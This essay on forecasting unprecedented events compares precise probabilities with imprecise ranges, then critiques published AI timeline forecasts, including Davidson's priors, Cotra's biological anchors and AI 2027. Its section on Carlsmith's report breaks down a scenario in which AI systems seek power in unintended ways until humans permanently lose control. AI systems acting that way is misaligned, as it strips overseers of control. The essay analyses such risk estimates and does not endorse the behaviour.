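A task can become so much harder that forecasters have no skill left. Lewis's argument requires them to have only a little, because if the donor has nothing else to go on, even a guess that is right 51% of the time is better than flipping a coin. But people can do worse than chance. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni 2025) cites research by Tetlock in which undergraduates forecast less accurately than random guessing would have. Lewis cites a study by Mellers and colleagues as evidence that undergraduates beat chance. Both results can be right about the questions they cover, and nobody knows which set the donor's question more closely resembles.

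### One word for coins and for Mars

Many people feel that a coin has a probability of coming up heads but that a landing on Mars has no probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) name John Stuart Mill and Keynes among those who doubted that unprecedented events have probabilities.

In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander defends using the word "probability" for both coin flips and unprecedented events. One reason is clarity, since a space agency would plan differently for a 5% and a 25% chance of a Mars landing by 2050, but "unlikely" could describe either. His main argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters. If they give a 17% chance that a president will face impeachment, that number has useful properties. Events they put at 17% happen about 17% of the time, the number rises and falls sensibly with the news, and an oil trader would do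 better relying on it than on some other number. Alexander sees no reason not to call it the chance of impeachment, and says that anyone who objects can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

This argument works well for the impeachment forecast, because Samotsvety have a record on similar questions. But Alexander then gives his own shmrobabilities of 66% for a Mars landing before 2050 and 20% for AI destroying humanity before 2100. The 17% had its useful properties because of a record, and calling these numbers shmrobabilities too doesn't give them the same properties. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about politics, but thinks a number is still the clearest way to express a lightly held opinion.

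He also argues that a probability doesn't have to convey how much a person knows. He compares a fair coin, a coin biased towards an unknown side, and an unknown process whose two outcomes someone has arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails" without revealing which is which. The chance of heads is 50% in all three cases, although we know far more about the fair coin than about the unknown process.

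The difference between a fair coin and one of unknown bias matters as soon as there is more than one flip. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in a row. If every bias is equally likely, that chance is 1 in 11, by the reasoning behind the rule of succession. After three heads, the chance of a fourth is still 50% for the fair coin but 80% for the coin of unknown bias. Someone who hears only "50%" can't tell how to combine the forecast with others or how to revise it. Alexander answers that they can ask how much thought and evidence went into it.

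Lewis's more systematic answer is to give one number and also say how resilient it is, meaning how little it would change with more thought or evidence. The 50% for a fair coin is resilient, but a guess about whether economic growth will be good for people in the distant future is fragile and might change a great deal. Lewis therefore thinks that donors should spend much more time on such questions and less on refining estimates of how many lives a net saves.

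Alexander's unknown process is the case most like an unprecedented question, but its 50% depends on the labels being hidden, which makes the more likely outcome equally likely to carry either label. The labels on a question about AI aren't hidden, yet Alexander writes that someone with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. As with any use of the principle of indifference, that answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* also attacks his use of 50% and calls for forecasters to state their assumptions. Alexander's wider case doesn't need the 50% claim because, as he points out, nobody has zero knowledge. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, although AI seems more likely to do so than a trivial invention.

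### Knowing what the game is

According to theviolethour, naming a probability is not always the right way to start. A newcomer to poker who has never heard of a card game has the wrong list of possibilities, and adjusting the probabilities on that list will not help.

The AI researcher Nate Soares, quoted by theviolethour, gives an example of how a correct calculation can hide this problem. Someone has 15 bits of evidence that Mars is in the east and 14 bits that it is in the west. Each bit doubles the odds, so the one-bit difference gives odds of 2 to 1 for the east, or 67%. The arithmetic is right if Mars stays in one place, but a better response to such strong evidence on both sides is to wonder whether Mars moves.

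The best-known mathematical case for acting on personal probabilities has the same limitation. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if they were weighing outcomes by a single set of probabilities. The proof assumes a complete list of the possible states of the world. Savage thought it ridiculous to plan a whole life from such a list, and beyond human power even to plan a picnic from one. He knew that people work instead with simplified lists, which he called small worlds, as when a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. Because the theorem assumes that the list is complete, it gives a forecaster no way to check whether a small world has left out something important.

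Knight called measurable chances, like the insurer's, "risk" and the rest, like the manufacturer's, "uncertainty". In *The Black Swan* (2007), the former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb called the mistake of treating life as if it had the tidy odds of casino games the "ludic fallacy" (from the Latin for "game"). He pointed out that even a casino's own business doesn't have such odds. One casino he studied had sophisticated methods for managing gambling risks, but its largest losses had nothing to do with gambling, including one that came when a tiger maimed the star of its main show.

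Taleb and his co-authors later applied this criticism to forecasting tournaments in *The Probability Conflation*, a reply to Tetlock and others. The paper argues that expert judgement fails to reflect extreme risks and that tournaments don't fit the methods statisticians use to assess such risks. One difficulty is that the probability of a disaster is different from its expected size. Suppose two towns each have a 1% chance of a flood that does more than $10 million of damage. In one town such a flood would cost about $20 million, and in the other it could cost $5 billion. A tournament question about the $10 million threshold would have the same correct answer for both, even though the second town needs much stronger defences.

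The philosopher of science John Norton argues more generally that no rule for drawing conclusions from evidence works in every subject, and that facts about the subject have to justify the rule. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can conclude that all bismuth does, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element melt at the same temperature. We can't draw the same conclusion about wax from a few samples that melt at 91°C, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Norton thinks facts about the subject have to justify the use of probabilities too. A coin's symmetry and stable behaviour justify it for coin flips, but without such facts, he argues, assigning a probability adds structure that the evidence doesn't have.

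Superforecasters' probabilities for political questions are accurate enough for Friedman and colleagues to measure how much accuracy is lost by rounding them. Norton's standard might seem to rule these probabilities out, because nobody can point to anything in politics like the symmetry of a coin. A defender of Norton could answer that the forecasters' record is itself a fact about the subject, and that it supports probabilities for questions like those on record. The defender would still have to say which questions are similar enough.

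To judge whether a good record extends to unprecedented questions, theviolethour also considers how the forecasters succeeded and whether similar forces drive the distant events. We expect rain to wet the pavement tomorrow because it always has, and also because we know roughly how it does so. The forces that led earlier leaders into wars are likely to operate again, so theviolethour is happy to rely on forecasts of near-term wars. But theviolethour remains sceptical of forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

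An explanation of how good forecasters succeed matters more as their record becomes less relevant to the question. It may be too much to ask for one, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But those doctors had seen aspirin work in patients like their own, and a forecaster facing an unprecedented question has no similar cases to go on.

A dispute about the cryptocurrency exchange FTX raised the question of whether a bad record also carries over to unprecedented questions. FTX's collapse in 2022 brought down the Future Fund, a charitable fund that had paid for work on threats to human survival. The economist Tyler Cowen remarked that hardly anyone associated with the fund had foreseen the threat to the fund itself, which made him sceptical that they could predict threats to humanity. Alexander responded with a parody in which critics dismiss a climatologist's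 forecasts because he failed to predict a shooting in his own neighbourhood. According to theviolethour, the comparison fails because a climatologist has detailed models of one subject, while the people around the fund relied on general judgement about which dangers deserve attention, and that judgement had just failed. One failure is weak evidence, but if general judgement carries over from ordinary questions to distant ones, as Lewis's argument requires, its failures have to count along with its successes.

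### Ranges that widen with novelty

DiGiovanni accepts that superforecasters beat chance in politics but argues that nobody knows how much of their skill carries over to the far future. Estimating how much carries over is also a forecast, and there is no track record for forecasts of that kind.

Suppose a forecaster with an excellent short-range record gives an unprecedented event a 70% chance, while loosely similar events have happened 10% of the time. We should say 70% if the forecaster's skill carries over completely and 10% if none of it does. Giving the two figures equal weight produces 40%. If any weight on the forecaster from 20% to 80% is defensible, the answer could be anywhere from 22% to 58%. Lewis would choose a number in this range and call it fragile. DiGiovanni would keep the range, and he thinks ranges should widen gradually as questions become less like those on record.

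The usual model of an imprecise credence is a set of probability distributions, each a complete and consistent way of assigning probabilities. The range for an event runs from the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives it to the highest. According to DiGiovanni, a range means that the person has reasons pointing both ways and no basis for narrowing it further. DiGiovanni stresses that it is not a guess about where more thinking would lead, and does not mean that every number in it is equally plausible.

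DiGiovanni starts with a decision rule called maximality, which ranks one option above another only if it has a higher expected value, or average result, under every distribution in the set. For example, an investor might think that a new kind of power station has a 20–60% chance of working. Investing gains $10 million if it works and loses $5 million if it doesn't. The investor could also invest through a broker, who charges $1 million, or buy a half share, which adds $0.2 million in legal fees.

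| Option | Expected value at 20% | At 40% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Invest directly | −$2.0 million | +$1.0 million | +$4.0 million |
| Invest through the broker | −$3.0 million | $0 | +$3.0 million |
| Buy a half share | −$1.2 million | +$0.3 million | +$1.8 million |

Investing directly beats using the broker at every probability, so maximality rules out the broker. Maximality permits the other three options, because the ranking of any two of them reverses somewhere between 20% and 60%. An investor with a precise credence of 40% would invest.

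Having no preference is also different from being indifferent. Someone whose credence was exactly one in three would expect the same from investing directly as from doing nothing, so a subsidy of one dollar would make them prefer investing. For the investor with a range, even a subsidy of $100,000 leaves investing better at some probabilities and worse at others. DiGiovanni's own example is a person who can't tell whether a pause in AI development would make a catastrophe more or less likely. If the number of people who have signed a letter in favour of a pause grows from 34,000 to 40,000, that is evidence for the pause, but it may not be enough to make the person prefer one.

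Lewis objects that a single distribution in the set can block a decision that all the others support. He argues that people usually have some sense of which probabilities are more reasonable, and should use it to weight the distributions and arrive at one number. DiGiovanni replies that people's reasons for those weights conflict just as much, and that the average depends on what one averages. Suppose a project needs three independent steps to succeed, each with a 60–90% chance. The chance that all three succeed is between 22% and 73%, and the midpoint is 47%. Using the midpoint for each step, 75%, gives 0.75³, or 42%. Lewis has the stronger argument in this example, because 42% and 47% are much closer to each other than the ends of the range are. DiGiovanni's reply is stronger in cases like the project forecast, which was 20% or 50% depending on whether one measured years or speeds.

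Lewis also warns that a set of starting points can be too wide for evidence to narrow. Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads 70 times in 100 flips. The rule of succession gives about a 70% chance of heads on the next flip. But a set that represents complete ignorance also includes starting points that respond very slowly to evidence. A person who began with the confidence of someone who had already seen 10,000 heads would now say 99.7%, and a person who began as if they had seen 10,000 tails would say 0.7%. However many flips follow, the set contains starting points that respond even more slowly, so the range never narrows. Excluding them solves the problem, but Lewis thinks it looks ad hoc to exclude them merely because they respond too slowly. DiGiovanni concedes that the edges of any range are partly arbitrary but considers a range less arbitrary than a single number.

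Some critics think maximality permits so much that the whole approach must be wrong. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has argued that it would allow the donor to choose either charity, because some reasonable way of weighing the long-run effects favours Make-A-Wish. DiGiovanni replies that maximality gives clear advice about ordinary goals. For example, no reasonable distribution assigns a lower risk to wandering blindly into traffic than to using the pavement. If the rule gives little advice about improving the whole future, the problem may be that the goal is too ambitious. He adds that disliking a moral conclusion is not evidence for a more precise belief.

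People still have to act, and Soares argues that every action is a kind of bet. DiGiovanni answers that a choice doesn't have to reveal a hidden probability, because people can choose for reasons other than total consequences. The donor, for example, might feel a duty to help people who are dying now. This answer is less useful to someone like the investor, who cares only about consequences.

The argument continued in 2026, when an online forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's position. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 essays. The philosopher Elliott Thornley won first prize, but the judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, did not award a further prize of up to $50,000 for an outlier.

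One of the critiques discussed there accepts ranges but tries to get more advice out of them. It proposes discarding any option that is not the best under any distribution, and choosing one that is uniquely the best under at least one. This rule would remove the half share in the table, which is never the best option because doing nothing is better at low probabilities and investing directly is better at high ones. Maximality permits the half share only because neither alternative beats it at every probability in the range. A judge called the argument "really neat" but was not much moved by it. The investor would still have to choose between investing and doing nothing.

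Another essay, *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, compares the problem to chess, where a move that wins a piece can turn out to be a blunder once the player looks further ahead. Chess programs estimate how much they are likely to have missed, and use that estimate to decide when to stop searching and play the best move found so far. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can act sensibly without seeing every consequence. But a chess program has the rules built in, and its designers can measure how often a deeper search changes the move it picks, while the newcomer at the poker table has neither advantage.

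*The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) uses simulation because the debate had become an exchange of intuitions. It compares artificial agents that act on best guesses with agents that respect probability ranges. DiGiovanni had already objected that whoever builds such a test must decide which problems the agents face and how often, which requires the very probabilities in dispute. In his 2026 summary, *Cluelessness*, he admits he is somewhat confused about what standard people with limited knowledge should use to judge their actions, and invites more criticism on that point.

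### Probabilities as grounds for policy

Some sceptics accept probabilities for one-off events but don't want governments to rely on them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander about the principle but are concerned about political legitimacy. A government that restricts people's actions, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes the public a justification that reasonable people can accept, because citizens can't opt out of a law.

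Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases or by deriving it from a reliable model. For asteroids, scientists can do both. They can estimate how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor think that there are no similar cases or reliable models for human extinction caused by AI, so only the forecaster's record is left to justify a probability.

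They don't think a good record helps much with unprecedented questions. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, nobody would take the forecast seriously. The example is persuasive partly because almost everyone already considers an alien landing extremely unlikely. If the same person gave a 5% chance to a new kind of financial crisis, the forecast would be harder to judge.

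They also argue, more technically, that an ordinary record is almost no evidence of skill with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. The two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each would have to answer about 100 million questions under logarithmic scoring, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

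These numbers are so large because the forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events, and luck therefore outweighs the difference in their skill. If they answered the same questions, about 80,000 questions would be enough under the Brier score. If every event also had a true probability below 1%, about 800 would be enough. Tournaments could therefore measure skill with rare events, but IARPA's mostly left such events out. Even a forecaster who passed such a test would have shown skill only on other rare events, and someone would still have to argue that it extends to extinction.

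Hickman (2024), who works for Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that everyone makes forecasts, including people who call a risk "negligible". She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make a forecast when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, and asks by how much. Numbers also let people follow a changing situation. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecast rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after a commentator had written that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

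The invasion had precedents, but Hickman believes that numbers help with extinction too, because giving them shows what people expect to happen first. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million. The sceptic also sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already makes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. The mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said "negligible" and "still very unlikely". But the inconsistency doesn't show which of the figures should change.

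*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* tries to avoid the need for an exact number by arguing that even a 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive justifies precautions and urgent research. This would settle the matter if everyone agreed that the chance is at least 1%, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can tell 1% from 0.01%. They fear that multiplying a made-up probability by billions of lives could justify almost any measure, and they prefer policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. Their approach resembles maximality in favouring measures that are worthwhile across a whole range of probabilities. It has a similar drawback, because it rules out a measure that would prevent a catastrophe at great expense, even if the risk turns out to be high.

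### Where evidence could change minds

Lewis's argument works only if accuracy declines slowly enough, as questions become less familiar, that some remains on the least familiar ones. If a tournament rated its questions for novelty and forecasters lost their advantage on even moderately novel ones, a good record in political forecasting would be little reason to trust guesses about the distant future.

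According to theviolethour, whether a good record extends to unprecedented questions depends largely on why good forecasters succeed. If they do well mainly because they know that most things stay the same for a few months, their advantage should shrink on questions about large changes, but they should keep more of it if they are good at working out how unfamiliar systems behave. Experiments could help distinguish these explanations by testing the same people in invented or simulated worlds where the status quo rarely lasts.

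Researchers have to settle subject by subject whether distant events share their causes with recent ones. Tetlock's experts did better than non-experts at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders, so one answer is unlikely to fit every question. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about small probabilities would be somewhat less convincing if forecasters could reliably tell 1% risks from 0.01% risks across hundreds of different hazards.

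DiGiovanni and Lewis disagree only partly about facts. Evidence that forecasting skill carries over well to unprecedented questions would narrow DiGiovanni's ranges, and evidence that it doesn't would make Lewis's numbers more fragile. But both could accept the same results and still disagree about whether a person with conflicting reasons should settle on one number.

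## AI forecasts built from chance rules and borrowed base rates

Several researchers have published numerical forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do, along with their calculations. They start with methods that work well elsewhere, such as Laplace's rule, multiplying probabilities or extrapolating a measured trend. But each researcher also has to choose a number that neither mathematics nor a long record can supply, and the result usually depends heavily on that choice.

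### Counting years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by the end of 2036 by treating its arrival much like the first success in a series of coin flips. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the usual date for the start of AI research, and has since learned only how much work went into the field and that it has not yet produced AGI.

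If each year counts as a trial, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, with 16 more trials to come by the end of 2036. The rule of succession gives 16/(64 + 16 + 1), or about 20%. Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 91% chance of success within ten years. He replaced the rule's 50% chance of success on the first trial with a much lower first-trial probability, 1/N. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is then:

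m/(N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central choice was N = 300, which gives 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or 4.2%.

The table shows how the chance of AGI by 2036 depends on the first-trial probability and the start date. Davidson considered 2000 because computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable around then, and 1650 because philosophers were starting to represent reasoning with symbols.

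| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The start date matters much less here than under Laplace's original rule, because 64 failures add little to the 300 already in the denominator. The forecast depends mainly on the first-trial probability, which Davidson could only narrow to between 1/1,000 and 1/100.

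Davidson's main evidence for it was the history of scientific fields in which researchers set out to develop an ambitious but feasible technology. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because such a list leaves out the failures, he cautiously assumed a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years, which corresponds to 1/300. He called all his arguments of this kind "fairly weak" and thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

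He also tried other definitions of a trial. In one, a trial is a 1% increase in the total amount of research ever done on AI. By his preferred measure, AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so each year contained more trials than it would in a typical field. In another, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. That amount had been growing even faster.

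| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson combined these versions using weights he set by intuition, and allowed some chance that AGI is impossible. His final estimate was 8%, and other plausible choices gave results from 1% to 18%.

If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar-year version will have fallen from 4.2% to 10/379, or 2.6%. AI systems improved greatly over those six years, but this version uses only the fact that AGI does not yet exist. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers were, and meant his result as a starting point for others to combine with that evidence. In 2021 he thought leaving it out made his near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were not nearly as capable as AGI. The same kind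 of evidence now suggests they were too low.

The version based on computation also required a forecast of spending. Davidson cautiously assumed that the largest training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than that. Davidson's other assumption was $100 billion. With his central settings, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% under the lower assumption and 13% under the higher one, so a thousandfold increase in spending less than doubles the forecast.

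### Multiplying six stages

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. He split this outcome into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The table shows his figures and how the overall estimate changes if each one moves by ten percentage points.

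| Claim | Carlsmith's figure | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
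| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| All six | 5.1% | 1.6% | 12.7% |

Multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the stages aren't independent like separate coin flips, because each figure is conditional on the earlier stages having happened. But modest disagreements compound. Someone who is ten points more worried than Carlsmith at each stage (five at the last, where his figure can't rise further) gets a risk about eight times that of someone who is ten points less worried. Carlsmith's own low and high figures for the stages gave totals of about 1% and 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about.

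Critics of this method, including the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue that it tends to give estimates that are too low. One reason is that people find it hard to imagine how much they would learn if the earlier stages happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three stages towards disaster has an 80% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each stage considered alone has a 45% chance, and multiplying the three figures gives about 9%. But if the first stage happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second stage has a 72% chance. If that happens too, the third has a 79% chance. The correct total is 0.45 × 0.72 × 0.79, or about 26%.

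The number of stages can also distort the answer. A forecaster who won't go above 80% for any stage will give a ten-stage disaster at most an 11% chance, however likely it is. And a catastrophe could happen by a route that skips a stage. For example, Carlsmith noted that someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

Carlsmith listed these problems himself. He replied that using fewer stages can have the opposite drawback of hiding how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. He also rewrote the argument with three claims, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. When he reworded the claims to describe how humanity would avoid disaster, he got about a 95% chance of avoiding it. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he had grown used to thinking about the original six claims. He would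 have added a percentage point or two for routes to disaster outside the argument.

Breaking a forecast into parts can raise or lower it, depending on what the forecaster holds fixed. Davidson tested versions of his model in which AGI requires one or more independent achievements, while keeping the chance of AGI within the first 100 years of research at about 25%. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% with one required achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring more achievements makes success in the early decades less likely, so more of the 25% falls in later decades.

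In May 2022, just over a year after publishing the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which stages he reassessed. The new estimate is well within the range of 1% to 40% that he had already calculated. The method did little to determine the original 5%, since slightly higher judgements would have produced 10%.

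### Borrowing from brains and evolution

Carlsmith based his 65% for the first stage partly on research by colleagues at Open Philanthropy. The organisation's best-known forecast was a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to a guide to the report by the research organisation Epoch AI, Cotra divided the problem into two questions, which were how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020 and when anyone could afford that much.

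Nobody had trained a transformative system, so Cotra answered the first question by analogy with the only known process that has produced general intelligence. But "training" a human brain could mean one person's childhood or the whole history of animal life. Cotra used six analogies, or anchors, and gave each a weight.

| What the training resembles | Arithmetic operations needed (median) | Weight |
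|---|---|---|
| One person growing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network that gets feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network that gets feedback within weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
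| All the activity of nervous systems since the first neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six figures are far too low. The largest figure is ten trillion times the smallest. Cotra reached it by assuming that 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm.

For the second question, Cotra extended existing trends. She projected that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better methods would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Spending on a single system would rise to at most 1% of the largest country's GDP. Combining all her estimates gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

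Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) argued that no such estimate could work. Its main example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing power from the retina and predicted that computers would match it by about 2010. His hardware forecast was accurate, as supercomputers reached his target in 2008, but the strong AI he expected to follow did not arrive.

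Yudkowsky explained the failure by dividing the problem into three parts. The first is how much computing power is available, which follows a fairly smooth trend. The second is how much researchers know about building minds, which is much harder to measure. The third is how much computing power AGI would need at a given level of knowledge, which nobody knows. An excellent forecast of the first is no use without the other two. He added that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount the brain uses is irrelevant. He compared relying on it to using the brain's 20 watts as a base rate for the power consumption of the first intelligent machine.

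He also questioned how fast Cotra expected methods to improve. By his reckoning, that rate implied that researchers could have matched any AI system of 2021 with 2006 techniques and about 50 times as much computation. He considered this absurd because the techniques that started the deep learning boom were only just appearing in 2006.

That rate was Cotra's most important mistake. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but she expected better methods to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 3.0. The computation effectively available for training grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected, because of this mistake and a smaller one about the amount of computation.

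The most heavily weighted anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ operations. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, used about 3 × 10²³, a factor of 10¹¹ fewer. If we simplify by assuming a constant growth rate, the number of years needed to close this gap is 11 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Yearly growth in effective computation | Years needed | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
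| 3.6-fold, as expected in 2020 | 19.8 | 2040 |
| 8.3-fold, correcting only the improvement in methods | 12.0 | 2032 |
| 10.7-fold, correcting both errors | 10.7 | 2031 |

Cotra's own median was later than 2040 because she expected some trends to slow down and gave weight to more demanding anchors. But the table shows that an error in one parameter could move the forecast this much because it compounds every year. The analyst John Crox found a similar effect in 2025. When he put Epoch AI's newer figures into an updated model that Davidson published in 2023, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

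The mistaken rate was a base rate that Cotra borrowed mainly from a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She then lowered it, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear benchmark than on general intelligence. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements. Cotra's adjustment was sensible in principle, but it moved the rate further from the truth.

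Cotra had said that she spent less time on this parameter than on any other main part of the model, and she treated it as a single value. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that using single values for such important quantities made the model overconfident. A range that included threefold yearly improvement would have given much more probability to early dates. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median Alexander considered current in early 2026. By 2022 she had already moved her median earlier, to 2040.

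Alexander concludes that the biological anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. He also thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI before 2050, but that his prediction that a new approach would make calculations like Cotra's obsolete had not come true so far. Unlike the growth rates, which can be compared with data, nobody can test the anchors until someone builds AGI and counts the operations. Until then, a date that looks right may still come from two errors that offset each other. Alexander says it is hard to tell whether the averaging worked as intended or Cotra was lucky.

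The forecasts of Davidson, Carlsmith and Cotra also have inputs in common, so an average of them is weaker evidence than an average of three separate forecasts. All three worked at Open Philanthropy. Davidson used Cotra's projections of computing prices and Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, and he relied on the same 44-fold improvement in image recognition to compare the value of research with that of computation.

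### Extending a trend by judgement

A newer method extends a measured trend in what AI systems can do, without reference to the brain. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems overtake the best human programmers in early 2027 and become superhuman at nearly everything by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said their forecast relies substantially on intuition. One of the models behind it uses estimates from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of how long a software task can be before AI systems usually fail at it. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need, and this limit had been doubling every few months.

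To use the trend, a forecaster has to choose the task length at which an AI system would count as a superhuman programmer and decide how quickly the remaining doublings will come. The forecast gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table compares this curve with a constant rate, assuming the first doubling takes five months.

| Doublings needed | Constant rate | Each doubling 10% quicker |
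|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 13 | 65 months | 37 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| No limit | Never | 50 months |

On the accelerating curve, AI systems can handle tasks of any length after 50 months, because the doubling times add up to 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a physicist, published a critique of the timeline models, mainly of this curve, which titotal thought had little support from theory or data. Once a forecaster adopts the curve, more evidence about current abilities barely changes the forecast. In the table, an AI system that needs 20 doublings instead of 10 can currently manage only tasks about a thousand times shorter, but it reaches the target just 11 months later. Titotal also showed that curves with very different futures fit the few existing measurements about equally well, a point Leibniz had made about comets.

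The case for acceleration is that someone who can complete a one-year project may need few new skills to complete a two-year one, whereas going from an hour to two hours may require learning how to plan. If so, later doublings should be easier. The argument is plausible, but it gives no reason to choose 10% over 3% or 20%, and it doesn't show when the acceleration should begin.

The authors corrected some errors after the critique and later replaced the models. The new model, released in December 2025, predicted the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because the authors now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out and had moved to about 2030 by the end of 2025. The target is also a matter of judgement. Alexander reports that the team guesses AI will start seriously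 improving itself when it can handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months, and he warns that METR's measurements don't translate perfectly into real work. Alexander co-wrote the scenario, so he has a stake in the view that timelines like Cotra's were too long.

### Which past cases resemble AI

All these forecasts depend on which past cases the forecaster considers similar to AI. Davidson made his choices explicit by estimating a first-trial probability from each of several reference classes. The table converts some of his estimates into chances of AGI by 2036, using his formula with yearly trials and 64 failures since 1956.

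| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field tried to develop, cautious reading | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| The same class, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 12% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |

The figures are closer together than one might expect from such different classes, partly because they all use the same formula and start date. The largest gap is between two estimates from the same class, which differ in how much they allow for failed projects missing from Davidson's list.

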